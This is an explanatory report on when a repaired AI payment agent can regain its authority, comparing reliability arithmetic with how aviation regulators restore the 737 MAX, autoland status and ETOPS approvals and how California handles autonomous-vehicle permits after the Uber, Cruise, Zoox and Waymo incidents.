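The textbook chapter on IEC 61508 describes a calculation by Littlewood and Rushby that suits this design. They consider a system with a complicated channel that does the work and a very simple one that can bring the system to a safe state. The simple channel may be free of faults altogether. An upper limit on the chance of a dangerous failure is then

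C + (1 − C) × A × B

Here A is the expected failure probability of the complicated channel, B is the probability that the simple channel has any fault, and C is the probability of a common cause that makes both fail. The formula pessimistically assumes that the simple channel, if it has a fault, always fails when needed.

With the uniform prior, one error in 3,000 payments gives the payment agent an expected error rate of about 1 in 1,500. If the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the rule has a fault, the agent and the rule together would let a wrong amount through about once in 150,000 payments. If each payment also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a common cause of error, such as a corrupted invoice that misleads both the agent and the rule, the limit on that rate rises to about 1 in 9,400, almost all of it from the common cause.

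This repair can therefore be very effective even when the failure stays in the record at full weight. However, the result is an expected rate, not a 99% bound, and it covers only errors the rule is meant to catch. The value of C also needs a good argument. The chapter cites British nuclear practice, where an owner may not claim a common-cause probability below 1 in 100,000 per operating hour. A mistaken requirement is one such cause, as in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where the software did what its requirements specified.

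**A changed tool or prompt.** Suppose the fault was in a currency converter, and the log shows that the agent used it for 400 of the 3,000 payments, including the one that went wrong. If the engineers correct only the converter, the other 2,600 payments still count, but the company should set aside all 400 that used the converter, including the 399 that succeeded.

To reach the equivalent of 4,603 clean payments in the usual mix, the agent still needs about 1,600 ordinary payments, plus about 400 extra foreign ones to replace those the company set aside. If the company waited for enough foreign invoices to arrive, it would need about 4,600 payments, no fewer than after a full restart. The analysis saves time only if the company can test the converter separately on realistic foreign invoices. The analysis also depends on the converter's description staying the same, because the model reads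 that description even when it doesn't use the converter. If the agent keeps a memory, a foreign payment may influence later domestic ones.

The effects of a changed prompt are harder to contain, since the model reads the prompt before every payment. A prompt also doesn't qualify for the rule on settings in DO-178C. Under that rule, engineers can change a configuration table without verifying the program again if they have already shown that the program handles invalid data and every value within stated limits. A maximum payment of £10,000 could meet that condition, but nobody can define the full range of acceptable sentences in a prompt and show that the model handles them all.

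The company can still measure how much the new prompt changed the agent's answers by replaying old invoices through both versions. It should first run the old agent twice, because language models often give different answers to identical inputs. If those two runs differ on 5 of 3,000 invoices, and the old and new agents differ on 6, the new prompt has had little visible effect on these invoices. If the old and new agents differ on 60, the prompt has changed far more answers than the engineers intended, even if most of the new answers are acceptable.

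If the repair was fine-tuning, the engineers can't set aside some past payments and keep the rest as evidence, because the agent might now handle any of them differently. The old record is still a reason to expect reasonable performance, but they can't determine how much weight to give it by analyzing the change. The tests should include new domestic invoices as well as foreign ones, and check whether the agent still refuses fraudulent requests and asks for help when it is unsure.

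The company could still use some of the old evidence if it kept the original model for domestic invoices and sent only foreign ones to the fine-tuned model, with a simple program to sort them. The domestic record would still apply because the same model would be doing the same work. This is the same split as with the currency converter, and the company would also need to test the sorting program.

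If the repair replaces the base model, the first 3,000 payments become mainly evidence about everything around the model. They show the mix of incoming invoices and whether the payment tool works, and they provide test cases with known answers. They are also weak evidence about the team that built the agent, but they don't show how often the new model makes mistakes.

A higher score on general benchmarks isn't enough to show that a new model will be as reliable in the system as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable, because the specification may misstate what the system needs. For example, the old model might always have written dates in the order the payment tool expected, although nobody had listed that as a requirement.

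The company can gather new evidence without risking money by running the new model in shadow mode, where it prepares payments alongside the existing process but never sends them. Guidance for DO-278A accepts this kind of operation as a possible source of service experience. Shadow mode can't show how the agent would handle the consequences of its own payments, such as a supplier's complaint, so it can't replace all of the supervised work.

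A company using a hosted model may not know that such a repair has happened, because the supplier can replace the model without changing its name. The FAA expects operators to be able to verify the part number of software after loading it into an aircraft. Similarly, an agent's owner needs a fixed model version, recorded with every payment. Without it, the 3,000 payments may come from several systems, and nobody can tell which system failed.

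### Keeping the failure with the successes

An owner has an incentive to call the repaired agent essentially unchanged to get credit for its 2,999 correct payments, and significantly changed to have its error disregarded. Accepting both descriptions gives the full-credit requirement of 1,603 further payments, compared with 3,635 if the agent is treated as unchanged and about 4,600 if it is treated as new.

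The consistent default is to carry over both the successes and the failure, or neither, unless there is evidence for separating them. In the currency converter example, that evidence is a log of which payments used the converter. The company uses it to remove the successes that depended on the faulty part along with the failure. An owner who deleted only the failure would skip about 400 test payments, all on the part of the system that had just gone wrong.

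Further faults are also likely to be in the component that failed. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical software library in which typically about 80% of the components had no known defects, so the known defects were concentrated in the rest. An error in the currency converter is therefore a reason to check its other results more closely, including those that seemed correct.

A regulator can be inconsistent in the opposite direction, treating the agent as new to discard its successes and as old to keep its failure. This is sometimes justified, because a repair may break things the agent used to do correctly without removing every cause of the error. The successes then lose more of their relevance than the failure does. But the regulator should have to point to that risk, just as the owner has to show that the fault is gone.

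Version names shouldn't decide whether a repaired system counts as the same system, because the owner chooses them. A company can call a one-line correction "version 2.0" or put a new model behind an old name. A better method is to give every configuration a permanent identifier and keep one continuous record across all of them, with each failure listed under the configuration that failed. Anyone who wants to exclude part of the record then has to say which part and show which change made it irrelevant.

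## How aviation restores equipment, aircraft types and crews

What aviation regulators require before restoring authority depends mostly on what went wrong. An aircraft that loses permission to land in fog may get it back after a repair and a single test, while the Boeing 737 MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months.

| What is at stake | Usual problem | What restores authority | What remains valid |
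|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft's automatic landings | Faulty equipment | A repair and a test, sometimes a practice landing | The approvals of the design and the airline |
| Long flights over water on two engines | Too many engine shutdowns | A review and corrective action | The service record, including the shutdowns |
| A whole aircraft type | A flaw in the design | A redesign, new tests, pilot training and work on each aircraft | The approval of the unchanged parts |
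| A pilot's right to carry passengers | Too little recent flying, or a failed check | A few take-offs and landings, or retraining and a new check | The licence and the logged hours |

### Automatic landing

Many airliners can land automatically when the pilots can see very little. If the landing system develops a fault, the aircraft can usually keep flying but may land only in better weather. This partial loss of authority is the closest parallel to the payment agent's demotion.

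The FAA divides these landings into categories. In Category I, the pilots must abandon the landing if they can't see what they need to by a set height of at least 200 feet. Category II allows a height as low as 100 feet, and Category III allows a lower height or none. An aircraft needs a matching status for Categories II and III. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) describes one acceptable way for an airline to manage that status.

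Under this guidance, the airline decides in advance what test each component needs after a repair. A built-in self-test may be enough, and systems certified as continuously monitored need no test after maintenance. An aircraft can therefore regain its full status without a demonstration landing. For example, in a sample procedure from Sofema Online's *Example Low Visibility Operations (LVO) All Weather Operations (AWOPS) Maintenance Procedures*, a technician replaces or repairs the faulty unit, does the check in the maintenance manual and returns the aircraft to Category II.

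More is required when the cause of a fault is uncertain. If mechanics can't reproduce the fault, they sometimes swap components between systems to see whether it moves with one of them. The FAA then calls for a test of the whole system, removal of the aircraft's low-visibility status, or both. If a fault keeps coming back, the aircraft must stay at the lower status until someone verifies that the repair worked.

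A practice automatic landing in good weather is one way to verify a repair. On an aviation forum, a poster called SR71 (2006) quoted an engineer who used this method when a repair was uncertain or there was no time for the full checks. The aircraft kept its lower status until a crew reported a successful automatic landing. This is an anecdote, not a requirement, but the method is sensible because the pilots can see the runway and take over if the system fails.

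An aircraft can also lose its status without any fault. To stay in Category III, it typically needs a satisfactory use of the system or ground check every 30 days, or every six months for Category II. The airline can't normally rely on results from the rest of its fleet. It should also downgrade an aircraft after maintenance by someone without the right training or authorisation.

First approval takes much longer. An airline with only Category I experience that wants to use Category III must make 100 landings with the system in Category I weather. At least 90% of the landings must succeed, and an FAA inspector should watch at least 10. Two six-month validation phases follow, during which the visibility limit falls in stages. An airline with more experience may need only 25 landings and shorter phases.

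This demonstration mainly tests the airline's maintenance, training and procedures. The manufacturer has usually shown during certification that the landing system itself is suitable. A broken radio receiver gives little reason to doubt either, so the airline doesn't have to repeat the demonstration after replacing it.

The landings alone would be very weak evidence of reliability. By a rule of thumb, 100 perfect landings would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails on less than 3% of landings. A system that fails on 1 landing in 10 would pass a single practice landing 90% of the time. The practice landing is a useful check on the repair, but almost all of the evidence that the system is reliable comes from elsewhere.

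The parallel is weaker for software repairs. When a mechanic replaces a broken receiver with a good one of the same kind, the aircraft returns to the configuration that the regulator approved. The payment agent's equivalent would be replacing a corrupted currency table with a fresh copy. Correcting a line of code can't restore the approved configuration, because that configuration contained the bad line. For some Category II equipment on privately operated aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a new approval after every alteration.

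### Long flights on two engines

If one engine fails on a twin-engined aircraft far out over the ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls long flights this far from an airport extended operations, or ETOPS. Each approval has a maximum diversion time, such as 120 or 180 minutes, and depends on how often the engines shut down in flight, which the FAA measures as shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over the past 12 months.

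Manufacturers must issue service information that keeps the worldwide rate within a limit. The Code of Federal Regulations sets this limit at 0.05 for 120-minute approvals. The rest of the rule, reproduced in a training sheet from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, sets it at 0.02 for 180-minute approvals. The 0.02 limit also applies to 120-minute approvals once every operator has completed the corrective actions that came with the approval.

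Under *Appendix P to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline must be able to show that it can achieve and maintain the required reliability before it gets approval, and must monitor its engines afterwards. The Code's airline rules also require it to investigate the cause of each reportable event and take corrective action that the FAA accepts. If its 12-month shutdown rate is too high, it must carry out what the Code's 2008 edition calls a "comprehensive review" of its operations, but the rule doesn't require it to start its approval again from zero.

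A review is a reasonable response, because one airline's rate can be high by chance. An airline with four twin-engined aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, logs 32,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown gives it a rate of 0.031 per 1,000 engine-hours for the year, which is above the worldwide limit for 180 minutes. After 12 months, the shutdown drops out of the rolling average whether or not anyone has fixed the cause, so the duty to investigate each event is essential.

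The FAA also gives credit for repairs before their effect appears in the record. Under *Appendix K*, which covers approval of an aircraft type, a manufacturer can get approval for 120 minutes with a shutdown rate of up to 0.05. If the rate is above 0.02, the manufacturer must list corrective actions that would bring it to 0.02. For an engine at the 0.05 limit, those actions must remove 60% of the shutdowns.

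This is similar to a fix effectiveness factor of 0.6, but the FAA keeps past shutdowns in the average at full weight and gives the credit as a forecast. Once all operators have made the changes, the worldwide shutdown rate has to stay at or below 0.02, so later service tests the forecast.

Manufacturers can also get early approval, before an aircraft has much service experience. They then need a system for tracking and resolving problems during the first 250,000 engine-hours worldwide. Under the text reproduced in ARSA (2023), manufacturers of twin-engined aircraft must keep this system in place until the shutdown rate is within the limit and the FAA decides that the rate is stable.

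That much flying is enough to tell the two limits apart. An engine with a true rate of 0.02 would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, and one with a rate of 0.05 would have about 12 or 13. The worse engine would have five or fewer only about 1.5% of the time. The payment agent's owner has a harder task, because a few thousand payments are likely to contain only a handful of errors.

Service on a different aircraft can count too. An applicant normally needs a minimum number of engine-hours on the aircraft and engine combination it wants approved. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA may accept fewer hours if there are compensating factors, including experience on another aircraft. But a significant portion of the total must still come from the aircraft for which the applicant seeks approval. This in effect limits how much experience on another aircraft can contribute,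 although the rule leaves the exact amount to judgment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) describes both accidents in detail. Both involved MCAS, flight-control software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

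After the first accident, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to correct the software. The aircraft kept flying in the meantime. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the second accident, and lifted the order on 18 November 2020.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) sets out the software changes:

- MCAS now needs readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, it shuts off for the rest of the flight.
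- It can act only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle. The old version could act again whenever the pilot used and released the trim switch.
- It can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilot is unable to control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.
- The two flight-control computers now check each other and stop false commands to the stabiliser.

Boeing also enabled a sensor-disagreement warning on every aircraft. Previously it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

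The FAA no longer allowed safe flight to depend on how quickly the pilots carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. After the first accident, a revised procedure had been the main protection.

#### Training and work on each aircraft

The FAA initially decided that an early version of the new software required only ground training. Boeing then changed the software several times, and in September 2020 regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the training together. They concluded that pilots also needed training in a flight simulator. The exercises include an MCAS activation near a stall, a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't, and a false sensor reading on take-off. According to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020), the FAA also had to approve each US airline's revised training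 programme.

Even with the new design approved, each aircraft needed corrective work before it could return to service. The order lifting the grounding (FAA, 2020) required owners to install new flight-control and display software and move some of the stabiliser wiring before further flight. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also lists a test of the angle sensors and an operational readiness flight for each aircraft. One flight can reveal a mistake in the installation, but it provides almost no evidence about rare design faults.

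The restored authority was also narrower than before. An airline could previously send out a 737 MAX with only one of its two flight-control computers working, but now both must work before a passenger flight.

#### What the FAA tested again, and what it didn't

The new flight-control software completely replaced the old software and had a new part number, but the FAA classified the change to the aircraft as neither "substantial" nor "significant". A substantial change would have required a complete investigation of whether the aircraft met the rules. Boeing instead had to show that the changed systems, and their effects on the aircraft, met the rules that already applied to the 737 MAX, while the rest of the design kept its approval.

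Some test results also carried over between models. Boeing used a similarity analysis to apply simulator results for the 737-8 to the larger 737-9.

The FAA still reviewed the affected systems extensively. It made every compliance decision itself, although it can delegate them. It spent more than 60,000 hours on the work, including about 50 hours of its own flight or simulator tests, and analysed more than 4,000 hours of company testing. Four airline crews also flew at least four of seven failure scenarios, such as the loss of a sensor on take-off, in a simulator. Boeing chose the scenarios because they were difficult, so the results can't be used to estimate how often crews would fail in ordinary service.

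An independent board reviewed all of Boeing's proposed changes. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists board members from NASA, the US Air Force and other bodies, none of whom had worked on the original certification. The FAA addressed all of the board's return-to-service recommendations before lifting the grounding.

The wider review found problems that hadn't caused either accident. Some of the stabiliser's wires were too close together to meet a 2007 safety rule, so Boeing rerouted them in 12 areas. Boeing and the FAA also identified a very unlikely computer failure that would have required pilots to respond quickly, which led to the cross-check between the computers. A test limited to the false sensor reading could have missed both problems.

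### Where the FAA and EASA differed

The European regulator, EASA, made its own assessment before it allowed the aircraft to return in January 2021. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes a review that began with MCAS and expanded to the whole flight-control system. EASA attributed the unsafe design partly to weaknesses in how Boeing assessed safety and recorded its assumptions about pilots, so it audited both Boeing and the supplier of the flight-control computers. The same concern about weak development processes appears in the guidance for DO-178C.

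The clearest disagreement was over the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is close to a stall. A faulty sensor can trigger it falsely and keep it going while the crew tries to deal with the failure. EASA confirmed in simulator tests that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed readings gave crews too much to do, and it accepted a new procedure that lets them silence the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. EASA's proposed directive (2020) included coloured caps to make the right breakers easier to find.

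The FAA tested the same idea in 42 simulator cases and rejected it. Pilots couldn't reach the breaker with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the warning but created new hazards that the crew didn't notice. The FAA concluded that the procedure was riskier than the noise.

Both regulators had the same data from Boeing, but they disagreed. This shows that more evidence doesn't always settle a restart decision, because regulators can weigh a distraction against a new hazard differently.

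EASA also left some work until after the aircraft returned to service. The pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator, so it still had to complete its own tests of one failure case. Boeing agreed to develop a further improvement to the angle-sensor system, build it into the 737-10 and later fit it to aircraft already in service. EASA considered the aircraft safe without these steps and treated them as long-term enhancements. A company could do the same with the payment agent, but only if it completed all repairs needed for safe operation before restoring the agent's authority.

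### Whether earlier flight hours counted

The FAA gave some weight to the record of the 737 NG, the generation before the 737 MAX. The MAX's crew alerting system is based on the NG's, which the FAA described as safe and effective after more than 170 million flight hours. The FAA also used past experience with similar failures on the NG, along with simulator tests, to support its view that crews could manage a false stick-shaker warning.

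This is a fair use of an earlier record because the alerting system had changed little. But the 170 million hours don't show how well crews handle a failed sensor, because almost all of them came from flights on which the sensor worked. The relevant count is the number of demands, meaning flights on which the sensor failed. EASA was also more cautious about the older design, noting that both generations relied heavily on the crew's reactions after a single sensor failure.

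The 737 MAX's own earlier flight hours didn't shorten its return to service. The FAA didn't require a set number of flights without a failure, and good flights before March 2019 couldn't offset the two accidents. In its directive, the FAA based its case for the new MCAS on analysis, simulation and flight tests.

A clean-run test wouldn't have been practical anyway. FAA rules require an aircraft to be able to continue safely after any combination of failures, unless the combination is "extremely improbable", meaning about a 1 in a billion chance per flight hour. By the usual rule of thumb, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Even 170 million hours without one would only show that the chance is below about 1 in 57 million per hour. The regulators had to rely mainly on evidence about how the system works, and the accidents had shown that Boeing's original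 analysis was wrong.

### Pilots

A pilot in the United States generally needs to have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers. A pilot who hasn't can qualify again by making another three, which an airline pilot does under supervision. An airline pilot who fails a proficiency check can't return to passenger flights until they pass a new one, usually after more training. In both cases the pilot keeps their licence and logged hours.

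Three landings are a tiny sample, so the rule depends on what people already know about pilots. A trained pilot who takes three months off loses some sharpness but rarely forgets how to fly, and the landings both test and refresh the skill. Examiners also know from long experience which skills go together, so they can use a few difficult manoeuvres to judge many others.

Software doesn't lose skill through disuse, and three correct payments wouldn't refresh the payment agent's skill unless it learns from them. They would also provide almost no evidence about its reliability, because an agent that errs on 1 payment in 100 gets three right 97% of the time. An agent can also handle a difficult invoice very well and fail on an easier one in an unfamiliar format.

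Retraining is riskier for a language model than for a pilot. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, whereas practising crosswind landings is unlikely to make a pilot worse at reading a fuel gauge.

A check on one pilot also applies only to that pilot, and an airline doesn't ground the others because one fails. But if a company runs 100 copies of the same agent, they all share the same software faults, so a failure caused by the software is a reason to demote every copy, much as the FAA grounded every 737 MAX. If the cause is one copy's memory or settings, demoting that copy may be enough, as with a single aircraft whose landing system is faulty.

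### Matching the test to the cause

Aviation regulators mostly keep the approvals that a failure doesn't call into question and concentrate new tests on its cause. The payment agent's owner could also match restart tests to the cause of a failure. If a currency table became corrupted, it may be enough to restore the approved copy and test it. If a line of code was wrong from the beginning, the owner needs the wider search for faults and the regression tests described earlier. If errors have become more frequent for no obvious reason, the owner should investigate before choosing a test.

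Short tests are safe in aviation partly because there is so much other evidence that the aircraft is safe. An aircraft with a broken receiver still has a certified design and an approved maintenance programme, and its pilots can land without the automatic system in good weather. The payment agent may have only its record of 3,000 payments. If its owner tests only the currency converter after a failure, the owner is still relying on that short record for everything else. To justify a shorter test later, the owner would need to gather more evidence during the original probation, for example by testing each tool separately and confirming that a clerk can take over when one fails.

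## How automated vehicles regain permits and driverless operation

An automated car builds a record under supervision, much as the payment agent does. After a serious crash, its maker may lose permission to run it without a driver, then change the software and apply to resume. California is the most useful place to study this because its rules set a probation measured in miles and several companies have tested there.

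The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver in the driver's seat, for testing without one, and for deployment, which means operation outside a testing programme.

### What a suspended company has to show

The California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit*, as in force in January 2025, required a company with a suspended or revoked testing permit to stop all testing on public roads. The company could resume once the DMV had verified that the deficiencies were corrected and had lifted the suspension. The clause did not require a set number of new miles. This was close to crediting the past record once a regulator confirms that the root cause is fixed.

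California approved new rules on 28 April 2026 that reworded this clause. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a suspended company must stop testing until it "has described how the deficiencies" behind the suspension "have been addressed". The clause no longer requires the DMV to verify the repairs, and it still sets no new mileage requirement. In practice, the DMV may check just as carefully as before, since it can suspend a permit again if it finds an unreasonable risk.

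The new rules are, oddly, more explicit about reversing a partial demotion than about ending a full suspension. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions. It can also require a test driver in the vehicle, which returns a driverless car to supervised work. To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

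A suspension can also keep a company from gathering new evidence. Read literally, both the old clause and the new one stop all public-road testing if the company loses either of its testing permits. The company would then have to test its repair in simulation, on a closed track or in another state. The DMV has not always stopped all public-road testing. When it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, it left Cruise's permit for supervised testing in force.

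### What the mileage requirements measure

A company that makes light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of automated driving with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one. For heavy commercial vehicles, the requirement is 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of which can be driven in other states if the company supplies the same reports for those miles. Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles.

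The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires the same distances again for deployment, and a driverless vehicle must cover them under a driverless testing permit. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the two phases total at least 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and 1,000,000 for a heavy one, including 200,000 in California.

These miles are a minimum distance. A company reports its failures, but they don't reset the count, so the requirement isn't comparable to the payment agent's 4,603 clean payments. Even 50,000 miles without an accident would be weak evidence about serious crashes. By the rule of thumb, they would show with 95% confidence only that accidents happen less than once per 16,700 miles, while human driving in the United States results in roughly one death per 80 million miles.

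Most of the argument for safety therefore has to come from elsewhere, mainly the safety case that the new rules require. The California DMV defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The company has to explain how it tests the vehicle, how it deals with failed tests, and how it has handled earlier safety incidents. It submits a description of the evidence, but not necessarily the evidence itself. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence can be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review what it receives.

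The California DMV also changed what counts as a failure during supervised driving. Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated mode switched off, even for routine or precautionary reasons. They now report only the times a test driver took over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably. The department found that the old figures gave little insight into safety, which is plausible, since a cautious company would have had more disengagements than a careless one.

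The narrower definition makes the record easier to compare but leaves more to the company's judgement. If a safety driver brakes because the car seems about to turn across a cyclist's path, and engineers later decide that nothing malfunctioned, the company may never report the event, even though it could have been a crash without the driver. The rules do require the company to report every relevant malfunction, even if its simulations predict that no crash would have followed.

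### Whether earlier miles still count

A company applying to test without a driver must have driven 50,000 miles "with a valid Drivered Testing Permit". The clauses on mileage and reinstatement don't address whether miles from before a suspension count, but those miles seem to fit that wording. The rules don't require the miles to be continuous or recent.

The mileage clauses also don't distinguish between miles driven on different software versions. A company could apparently reach 50,000 miles on a series of very different versions and then remove the driver from the latest one. The company must list each test vehicle's software version on its application, though, which gives the DMV a starting point for tracing changes.

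On the application form, the company reports all the miles each vehicle has driven in automated mode, but only the previous year's system failures, collisions and hard-braking events. Suppose a company has driven 200,000 supervised miles over three years, with 12 system failures in the first two years and one in the last. Its application would show 200,000 miles and one failure, although its full record has 13 failures, or about one per 15,400 miles.

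The form counts all the miles but only the failures within a rolling window, so dividing the miles by the failures would give a rate that is much too favourable. The DMV can correct for this because it also collects monthly failure reports and can ask for more information.

Some changes do require new evidence. A company with a driverless testing permit must apply for a modification before it makes any of these changes:

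- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours of operation
- the removal or alteration of a restricted condition, such as a limit on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle

The application requires at least 25,000 supervised miles for a light vehicle, or 250,000 for a heavy one, across the intended operating conditions. The California DMV explicitly requires a company expanding its operations to test with a safety driver first.

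Software updates aren't on the list, so a company may not need a modification to replace the program that predicts pedestrians' movements, though it needs one to run an hour later in the evening. The UN regulation on vehicle software, by contrast, requires manufacturers to assess every update. The DMV had proposed requiring companies to send a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its main elements, which would have covered some software updates. It dropped the proposal after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. Companies now describe the safety case when they submit an application or when the department asks.

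When the DMV approves one of the listed modifications, the two-year term of a driverless testing permit starts again from that date. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* presents this as a way to clear up confusion about the stages of a permit. The restart changes only when the company must next renew, without erasing or crediting earlier miles.

A suspension could still cause trouble if the permit's two-year term ends before the suspension does. The rules define a renewal as an application from a company that holds a valid permit, and a suspended permit isn't valid, so the company might have to file an original application and show 50,000 miles again. It could probably use its old miles, since nothing in the mileage clause excludes them.

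### How three companies returned

Uber, Cruise and Zoox each stopped after a crash and changed their software, but they resumed at different stages.

| Company | Crash | First stage after the pause | Furthest stage reached afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Death of a pedestrian, March 2018 | Human driving | Supervised automated driving |
| Cruise | Serious injury to a pedestrian, October 2023 | Human driving | Supervised automated driving |
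| Zoox | Minor collision with a car, April 2025 | Driverless operation | Public driverless rides |

#### Uber

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber stopped its public-road tests everywhere, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber also let its California permit lapse.

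The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Once it detected the danger, it delayed emergency action for one second, because Uber had programmed it to do so to reduce false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

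Uber returned to Pittsburgh's streets in steps, starting in July 2018 with employees driving the cars by hand. The company published a safety report in November and resumed automated driving there in December with Pennsylvania's authorisation. Two employees now sat in the front of each car, and the cars drove in daylight at no more than 25 miles per hour. The company had removed the one-second delay, kept the factory braking switched on and begun to monitor its safety drivers in real time.

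The most specific published evidence about the repair came from Uber running the sensor data from the crash through its newer software. The NTSB reported that the new version identified the pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Any claim for credit should start with a test like this, which replays the original failure, but the result shows little about how the software would handle other pedestrians.

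The additional safeguards, a second employee and a lower speed, were arguably more important than the software correction because they also reduce the harm from faults the engineers don't know about. Uber received a new California permit for supervised testing in February 2020 and agreed to sell its self-driving unit that December, before it had offered the public a driverless service.

#### Cruise

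On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It cited the danger to the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because Cruise had not initially told the department about the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operation nationwide.

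Cruise had to fix its software and regain regulators' trust. The software had misclassified the collision and pulled the car over when it should have kept it still, so in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how they respond after a crash. In January 2024, an outside law firm published its investigation, along with an engineering analysis of the crash, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. By then several executives had left.

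Cruise's recall report is unusual because it estimates the risk from the fault. Without the repair, the company expected a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a 50,000-mile road test of the old software would have had only about a 0.5% chance of including such a collision. Driving 50,000 miles without one after the repair would therefore have been almost no evidence that the repair worked. Cruise had to rely on simulation and analysis to show that, and road miles could only help reveal large new faults.

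In April 2024 Cruise resumed driving by hand in Phoenix, which let it update its maps. It added supervised automated driving there in May and later in Texas. It never returned to driverless operation, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. The case therefore doesn't show how a regulator would have treated the several million driverless miles from before the suspension, though Cruise didn't treat them as a reason to skip supervised driving.

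#### Zoox, and a repair that didn't hold at Waymo

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had a much shorter pause. On 8 April 2025, one of its empty driverless vehicles collided with a car in Las Vegas, without injuring anyone. The software had wrongly predicted what the other car would do as it approached from the side. Zoox paused its driverless vehicles, updated the software across the fleet, recalled 270 vehicles and returned directly to driverless operation.

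No regulator had suspended a permit, and the published evidence was mainly the company's own account of the fault and the update. A short pause is easier to defend when the crash is minor and the cause is specific. But in May, an electric scooter rider collided with a Zoox vehicle in San Francisco and fell beside it, and the vehicle started moving again while the rider was still close. Zoox issued a second software recall, for a different fault. The first repair may still have worked, but fixing one prediction error was weak evidence about how the vehicle behaved in other situations. Zoox opened its service to the public in Las Vegas that September.

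Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, kept operating while it repaired a fault that had caused its vehicles to repeatedly pass stopped school buses illegally. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update it had already installed. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that some violations happened after Waymo had told the district about software changes meant to prevent them. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

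By then Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company had published data showing that they had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That record is good evidence about ordinary driving. But the relevant count for this failure is the number of demands, meaning encounters with a stopped school bus, rather than total miles, just as demands were a better measure than flight hours for the 737 NG. A separate count of these encounters since the update would have shown the problem much sooner. The district wanted Waymo to stay away from its schools while buses were loading and unloading, which would have limited the demotion to the failing category, but Waymo kept operating.

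### Letting a small fleet earn a larger one

Each company that returned in stages assumed that a period of safe, limited operation justifies a modest expansion. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini expressed this assumption mathematically in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, a 2022 paper about automated vehicles. In the process they call confidence bootstrapping, safe operation of a small fleet first supports a claim about a limited amount of further driving. If that driving is also safe, the longer record supports the next expansion.

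The simplest version starts with the assessor's confidence, θ, that the vehicle has no fault that would cause a serious accident. This confidence comes from design analysis, simulation and track tests. With the remaining probability, 1 − θ, the vehicle has an unknown chance q of causing an accident on each mile. After n miles without an accident, the chance that the next m miles are also free of accidents is

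[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. As with the repaired payment agent, the worst case is a vehicle just safe enough to have survived so far.

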